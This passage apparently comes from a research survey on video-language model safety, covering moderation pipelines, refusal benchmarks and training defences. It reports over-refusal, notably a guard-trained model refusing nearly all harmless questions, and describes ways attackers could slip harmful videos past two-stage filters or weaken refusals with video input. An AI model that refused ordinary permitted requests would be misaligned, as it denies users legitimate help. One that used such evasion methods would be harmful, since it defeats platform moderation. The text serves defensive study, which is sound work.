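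The router in *Filter-And-Refine* compares videos with known violations, so it may miss a new kind of harmful video even if nobody has tried to disguise it. Adding new examples to the bank should help, but only after the platform has found some.

If SafeLens's sampled frames all miss a harmful scene, it may confidently label the video safe even if it judges those frames correctly. The slow path would not catch this error because it uses the same frames. A second stage would be more useful if it drew new frames from the original file, particularly from the gaps between the first ones.

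An attacker could also try to overload the second stage by uploading many harmless videos that the first stage is uncertain about. If every video took SafeLens's slow path, the average time would rise from 1.76 to about 5 seconds. The increase could be larger for *Filter-And-Refine*, because its large model normally receives only one upload in 40. An operator needs a limit on how much one account can send to the second stage. It also needs a rule for what happens when the queue is full, because letting the excess through unchecked would give the attacker another way past the guard.

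Random audits offer some protection against confident errors. Suppose SafeLens randomly chose 5% of the videos that the probe had already settled and sent them to the slow path. This would add about 0.17 seconds, or 9%, to the average time. An attacker's video would still have a 95% chance of avoiding the audit, but someone who uploaded 20 such videos would have a 64% chance of having at least one audited. Audits would also let the operator estimate how often the fast stage is wrong, if people checked a sample of the results and the audits used new frames.

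## Training a video-language model to refuse

Unlike frame filters and clip guards, safety training changes the protected model itself, so developers need to know why its refusals weaken when a video is present. Sun and colleagues measured this weakening with VideoSafetyEval, their benchmark of 11,400 video-question pairs in three sets of 3,800. They gave 21 models the questions from the set in which both video and question are harmful, with and without the videos. Adding the videos lowered the average defence success rate from 69.5% to 46.6%, and the models' relative losses averaged 34.2%.

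The harmful content of the videos explains only part of this. For four models, Sun and colleagues also report results on harmful questions paired with harmless videos:

| Model | Question alone | With a harmless video | With a harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 89.3% | 21.5% | 18.4% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.2% | 34.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.1% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 66.7% | 57.3% |

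Sun and colleagues conclude that harmful content is the main threat, but in three of the four models, a harmless video was enough to cause most of the drop. This comparison is rough because the harmless videos came with different questions.

The extra visual tokens do not seem to be the cause either. When Sun and colleagues turned still images into motionless videos and varied the number of frames from 1 to 60, the defence success rate hardly changed.

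### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may give a harmful answer because it does not recognise what the video shows, or it may recognise the harm and answer anyway. A failure to recognise harm cannot by itself explain the drop on VideoSafetyEval, because the typed questions were already harmful and the models often refused them when there was no video. Such a failure could explain harmful answers to harmless-sounding questions, where only the video reveals the harm.

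Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, tested both explanations on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 5,020 videos from three safety benchmarks, including Video-SafetyBench, and gave the models eight frames from each. Every video had a harmful question and a harmless-sounding one on the same subject, and the researchers asked both with and without the video. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses. The averages were:

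| Input | Harmful answers | Refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 14.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |
| Harmless-sounding question alone | 12.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| Harmful question with harmful video | 35.8% | 53.1% | 11.1% |
| Harmless-sounding question with harmful video | 48.3% | 14.2% | 37.4% |

To check whether the models understood the videos, Zhang and colleagues asked them about the setting, visible weapons, physical contact and the number of people. The models' average accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%. This is weak evidence that they can recognize harm, since a model can count the people in a room correctly without detecting that they are doing something dangerous.

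A smaller, more direct test on 300 videos compared each model's description of the harmful intent with a reference, and 89.9% of the 1,800 answers matched at least partly. If those videos were typical, misunderstanding could account for at most about 10 of the 48 percentage points of harmful answers. The test may have directed the models to the harm, so they may miss it more often when asked ordinary questions.

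Zhang and colleagues also measured how strongly each input activated the model's internal pattern for refusing. Using separate text and image data, they calculated a refusal direction:

w = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖

Here μ_refusal is the average of the model's internal vectors for refusals, and μ_other is the average for everything else. The refusal score of a new input is how far its internal vector points along w, averaged over four layers. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-sounding question scored lower than a harmful question alone. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that harmful footage triggers refusals less strongly than harmful text.

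However, the score does not always match behaviour. In InternVL3.5-8B, adding a harmful video to a harmful question raised the average score from 3.7 to 30.2, but the refusal rate fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than the comprehension tests.

Sun and colleagues provide further evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate skills. Holmes-VAD, a model trained to detect unusual events, was 85.0% accurate on the XD-Violence dataset, but its defence success rate on harmful video-question pairs was only 43.9%. Their own safety-trained version of VideoLLaMA3-2B was less accurate on XD-Violence, at 61.0%, but had a defence success rate of 89.5%.

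Recognition can still be the main problem in other videos, such as those in which Cao and colleagues made the harmful footage small, brief or blended. Training a model to refuse would not help much with these videos, because the model has to detect the harmful footage before it can refuse.

### SafeVid: training on written descriptions

If a model recognises harm but does not refuse, developers may be able to leave its visual encoder unchanged and train only the rest of the model. In *SAFEVID*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with about 350,000 preference pairs, each containing a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question about a video.

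The training data came from 12,377 videos covering 30 kinds of scene, such as forests, laboratories and fighting games. Three video-language models described each video, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions into one. Gemini 2.0 Pro used the merged description to write questions likely to draw an unsafe, unhelpful or false answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a model with known safety weaknesses, answered each question from the video itself, and its answer became the rejected one. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer from the description, with instructions to explain the danger and suggest safer alternatives rather than simply refuse.

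Wang and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_c | v, q) / π_ref(y_c | v, q)) − β log(π_θ(y_r | v, q) / π_ref(y_r | v, q)))]

The symbols mean the following:

- v is the video and q is the question.
- y_c is the preferred (chosen) answer and y_r is the rejected one.
- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model gives to it.
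- β controls how far the model may move away from the original. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all the pairs.

Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Both start at zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the logarithm for the preferred answer rises to 10 and the one for the rejected answer falls to −10, the input to σ is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss drops to about 0.13. Pairs the model already separates well therefore have little further influence on training.

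The table gives the share of safe answers before and after training, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVidBench, basic questions | 54.0% → 96.4% | 77.0% → 95.9% |
| SafeVidBench, questions rewritten by people | 46.2% → 85.9% | 59.8% → 89.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench (images with written words) | 42.0% → 74.3% | 68.2% → 81.9% |
| miniJailBreakV-28K (images) | 30.4% → 51.1% | 66.1% → 91.8% |
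| StrongREJECT (text only) | 1.0% → 22.7% | 77.3% → 99.7% |

The largest average gain, 42.39 points, was on SafeVidBench, which Wang and colleagues built. Its videos and questions do not appear in the training data, but the researchers produced its basic questions in much the same way as the training questions. The other three tests come from elsewhere, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved less on them. After training, the model still gave unsafe answers to 77% of the StrongREJECT questions. None of these three tests used video, so the results do not show how well the training protects against unfamiliar video attacks.

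Wang and colleagues did not test how often the trained models refuse harmless questions about harmless videos. They present their "helpful rate" as a check on excessive refusal, but the figures suggest it covers only the safe answers to harmful questions. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave safe answers to three of StrongREJECT's 313 questions (0.96%), and its helpful rate was 66.67%, or two out of three.

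General ability declined somewhat. On MMBench-Video, a set of ordinary video questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's average reasoning score fell from 1.14 to 0.99, although its perception score rose from 0.975 to 1.11. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores fell by about 5% on reasoning and 3% on perception. Both models did better on the part of the test that measures invented details.

### What a description leaves out

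GPT-4 never received the videos, so its preferred answers could not reflect details missing from the descriptions. A description could omit a brief gesture, an unfamiliar symbol or the exact order of two events, any of which could make an answer dangerous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions may miss such subtle details. LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2.5-VL also helped write the descriptions, so the training data may miss the same things as the models it was meant to improve.

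Wang and colleagues drew their videos from a general collection and kept those most typical of each kind of scene. Most of the footage is therefore probably harmless, and the danger comes from the question. Training on such pairs of videos and questions can teach a model to keep refusing harmful questions when a video is present, and VideoSafetyEval measures failures to do so. The pairs are less suited to teaching a model that harmful footage can make an innocent-sounding question dangerous.

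However, descriptions are much easier to produce than a large collection of labelled harmful videos. Training on 10% to 20% of the 350,000 pairs already produced large gains on the basic questions. The full dataset helped more on the rewritten questions and the outside image test.

### SEA: training on artificial video vectors

In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) use no videos for training. They start with 3,000 examples from a text-only safety dataset, 2,000 of them harmful. Another language model replaces the harmful phrase in a question with neutral words such as "this activity", so the harmful content has to come from the video input.

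Instead of making a video, Lu and colleagues create the vectors that the visual encoder might have produced from one. They start with the encoder's output for a blank video and adjust it until the model, when asked what the video shows, describes the harmful activity. The model's own weights do not change. The adjustment minimises:

L(E) = −½ Σₖ log p(yₖ | xₖ, P(E))

E stands for the artificial vectors and P for the projector. The sum covers two questions. The first, x₁, is what the video shows, and its target answer, y₁, is a sentence describing the harmful activity. The second, x₂, is about the video's style, and its target answer, y₂, is a style such as "documentary". Varying the style makes the training data more diverse. The resulting vectors would mean nothing to a person, but for training they only need to affect the model as a harmful video would.

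Each example took about 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The process reached its target for 93.7% of the examples on Qwen2-VL-7B, but many of the artificial videos worked only with particular wording. When Lu and colleagues reworded the question about the content, only 69.5% of the model's answers still contained the harmful activity, compared with 87.8% for the image model and 97.2% for the audio model.

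Lu and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-7B on the artificial vectors together with the neutral questions and safe answers. They compared this with training on the original text alone. The table gives attack success rates on their own benchmark, VA-SafetyBench, and accuracy on MVBench, a general test of video understanding:

| Training | Question alone | Generated scene | Written words in video | Scene followed by words | MVBench |
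|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 20.2% | 40.7% | 71.1% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning on text | 4.3% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning with SEA | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 62.3% |
| DPO with SEA | 1.8% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 63.0% |

The paper gives two sets of results for the untrained model, with averages of 34.5% and 52.7%. The table uses the lower set, which is probably correct. Two of the figures behind the higher average appear elsewhere in the paper as results for a single task.

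Training on text alone removed most of the harmful answers, even when the harmful content was in the video. The artificial vectors removed nearly all the rest. DPO was less effective than ordinary fine-tuning but preserved slightly more general ability on MVBench. On VideoMME, another general test, fine-tuning with SEA lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 61.0% on short videos and made almost no difference on medium and long ones.

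The training contained no real videos, so in one sense every video in the benchmark was new to the model. But the questions were similar to those in training, since both replace a harmful phrase with neutral words and refer the model to the video for the missing part. A test with real footage and naturally worded questions would be more demanding. Lu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

They also observed that models often gave safe answers because they had misunderstood the video. Attacks may therefore succeed more often as a model's understanding improves, unless its safety training improves too.

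### VideoSafety-R1: alarm tokens and a safety reward

Sun and colleagues' method, VideoSafety-R1, trains a model on 46,000 examples with real online videos, from the same pool as VideoSafetyEval. Labels mark whether the video and the question are harmful. The example response is a refusal if the question is harmful and an answer if it is harmless, whatever the video shows. A model could learn this rule from the questions alone. The rule also does not cover questions that are harmful only in combination with a video, like many in *V-DEAL*.

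In the first stage, Sun and colleagues add one trainable vector, called an alarm token, to the end of the visual tokens and another to the end of the text:

H′_vis = [H_vis ; a_v] and H′_txt = [H_txt ; a_t]

H_vis and H_txt are the original sequences, and a_v and a_t are the alarm tokens. A small classifier uses the model's final internal vector for each alarm token to predict whether that part of the input is harmful. The training loss is:

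L = L_base + 0.1 L_v + 0.1 L_t

L_base is the usual loss for predicting the words of the answer, and L_v and L_t are the errors of the video and text classifiers. This stage uses 6,000 safety examples and 4,000 ordinary ones. The model first trains without the classifiers so that it can adapt to the new tokens.

The second stage begins with 15,000 examples that teach the model to write its reasoning, an answer, and separate labels for the video and the question. Reinforcement learning on another 25,000 examples follows, with this reward for each response:

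r = r_format + α · r_ROUGE + r_v + r_t

r_format rewards the required layout, and r_v and r_t reward correct labels. r_ROUGE measures how many words the answer shares with a safe reference answer. Its weight, α, is 0.1 when both labels are correct and 0.6 otherwise, so the model has more freedom in its wording once it has judged the input correctly. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for all the model's responses to the same example:

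A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Responses with a positive A become more likely. The reward does not directly measure whether the answer is safe. A response with correct labels and a harmful answer would lose points only for differing from the reference, and that difference has a low weight of 0.1.

The training nevertheless worked well in the tests. The table gives defence success rates before and after:

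| Test | VideoLLaMA3-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSafetyEval, harmful video and question | 18.4% → 89.5% | 54.0% → 91.7% | 57.3% → 95.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench (images) | 30.1% → 89.2% | 31.2% → 80.6% | 34.2% → 98.0% |
| VLGuard (images) | 42.4% → 86.7% | 57.4% → 94.2% | 47.0% → 99.6% |
| FigStep (written requests in images) | 65.2% → 80.2% | 22.2% → 69.1% | 23.8% → 87.0% |

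None of the training data came from the three image tests, so the gains extend beyond the material the models trained on. Sun and colleagues also tested harmful questions written into the video frames, with harmless-looking typed prompts. In this test, VideoLLaMA3-2B's defence success rate rose from 10.6% to 95.7%. The model therefore also learned to refuse requests in the frames, although it could have learned the training rule from typed questions alone.

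General ability fell only slightly. Accuracy on five video benchmarks dropped by an average of 0.66 points, though Sun and colleagues report this only for VideoLLaMA3-2B. Writing out the reasoning also slowed responses, from an average of 5.1 seconds to 11.8 in a test on 50 examples.

Safety did not decline on longer videos within the range tested. On videos of two to six minutes, the trained VideoLLaMA3-2B had a defence success rate of 91.4%. Sun and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would hold for videos longer than six minutes. The model samples one frame per second, up to 180 frames, so in an hour-long video the frames would be 20 seconds apart.

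### Which parts of the training helped

Sun and colleagues also trained VideoLLaMA3-2B with some parts of the method left out:

| Training | VideoSafetyEval, harmful video and question | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 30.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.0% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning with alarm tokens | 78.1% | 38.3% |
| Fine-tuning with alarm tokens and classifiers | 83.1% | 40.3% |
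| Reinforcement learning only | 83.6% | 58.3% |
| Both stages, fixed α | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Both stages, varying α | 89.5% | 89.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 55.6 of the 71.1 points gained on videos like those in training. The alarm tokens and their classifiers added 9.1 points. They had little effect on the image test, where reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement. The same pattern appeared on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

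Sun and colleagues think this supports the view that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. The amount of data may also have contributed, because the second stage used 40,000 examples and the first only 6,000 safety examples. There is no result for ordinary fine-tuning on all 46,000.

### Refusing harmless requests

The last 3,800 pairs in VideoSafetyEval contain harmless questions, some of them about harmful videos. Sun and colleagues used them to measure over-refusal. They also compared VideoSafety-R1 with four other methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Self-Reminder only adds a safety reminder to the prompt. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on images, while SPA-VL and MM-RLHF use DPO on image data.

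| Method | Defence success rate, harmful video and question | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 2.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| MM-RLHF | 72.5% | 6.6% |
| SPA-VL | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| VideoSafety-R1 | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| VLGuard | 100.0% | 99.8% |

The model trained with VLGuard blocked every harmful request, but it was useless because it also refused almost every harmless one.

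SPA-VL's preference training on images achieved most of VideoSafety-R1's 38-point gain, with no false refusals in this test. This suggests that video data is less essential than VideoSafety-R1's result alone would indicate.

Over-refusal also depends on the model. VideoSafety-R1 reduced it from 1.0% to 0.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B but raised it from 0.7% to 13.4% on VideoLLaMA3-2B. Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to the lack of reinforcement learning in VideoLLaMA3-2B's original training. They consider it acceptable because, before VideoSafety-R1, the model refused 15.7% of the same harmless questions when asked without a video.

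Refusing 13.4% of harmless requests would be a serious problem for a service with mostly ordinary users. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the trained VideoLLaMA3-2B would, at its measured rates, handle about 90 of them safely and refuse about 1,327 harmless requests. The trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B would handle about 95 safely and refuse 99 harmless ones.

The true rates could be higher, because these questions are easy to recognise as harmless. Sun and colleagues had a language model write "positive" questions about each kind of harm, such as how employers can discourage substance abuse. Questions from a nurse about a dangerous dose, or from a film student about how a fight scene was staged, would be a harder test.

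The trained model also seems more cautious in other languages. When Sun and colleagues translated the harmful questions into nine languages, the defence success rate of the trained VideoLLaMA3-2B rose to at least 97.3% in each. But the helpfulness of its safe responses, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 4.6 in English to between 2.6 and 3.1, because it more often refused without explaining why. They did not report how often it refused harmless questions in those languages.

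### A cautious prompt instead of training

Zhang and colleagues used a prompt to try to get models to refuse without changing their weights. The prompt tells the model to consider both the video and the question, to refuse anything that could realistically enable harm, and to refuse when unsure. A longer version adds eight examples, each with a short description of a video and a safe reply.

They tested the prompt on half of their harmful videos, paired with harmless-sounding questions. The average attack success rate fell from 48.33% without the prompt to 0.80% with the short version and 0.09% with the long one. The often-quoted reduction of 48.24 points is for the long version, whose eight examples have identifiers from Video-SafetyBench, one of the test benchmarks. The short version avoids this overlap and did almost as well.

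On VA-SafetyBench, the prompt protected Qwen2-VL-7B as well as training did. Attacks succeeded 0.14% of the time with the short prompt and 0.24% with the long one, compared with 0.34% for SEA's fine-tuning and 3.56% for its DPO version. A prompt also works on a rented model whose weights the operator cannot change.

This result fits the idea that the models had recognised the harm but not acted on it. It is not strong proof, because the prompt may have made most of the models refuse everything. With the long version of the prompt, five of the six models refused at least 98.5% of the requests. One of them, InternVideo2.5-8B, had given safe answers without refusing in 44.4% of cases before, but refused every request with the long prompt. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refused only 26.2% of requests and gave safe answers to nearly all the others.

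Zhang and colleagues did not try the prompt on harmless videos, so its over-refusal rate and its effect on general ability are unknown. The instruction to refuse when unsure could lead a model to refuse many ordinary questions about news footage, medical videos or action films. Self-Reminder's milder wording caused no false refusals in Sun and colleagues' test but raised the defence success rate by only 8 points. The safety instructions that Kang and colleagues tested had very different effects on different models. An operator would need to test a prompt on the model in use, with both harmful and harmless videos.
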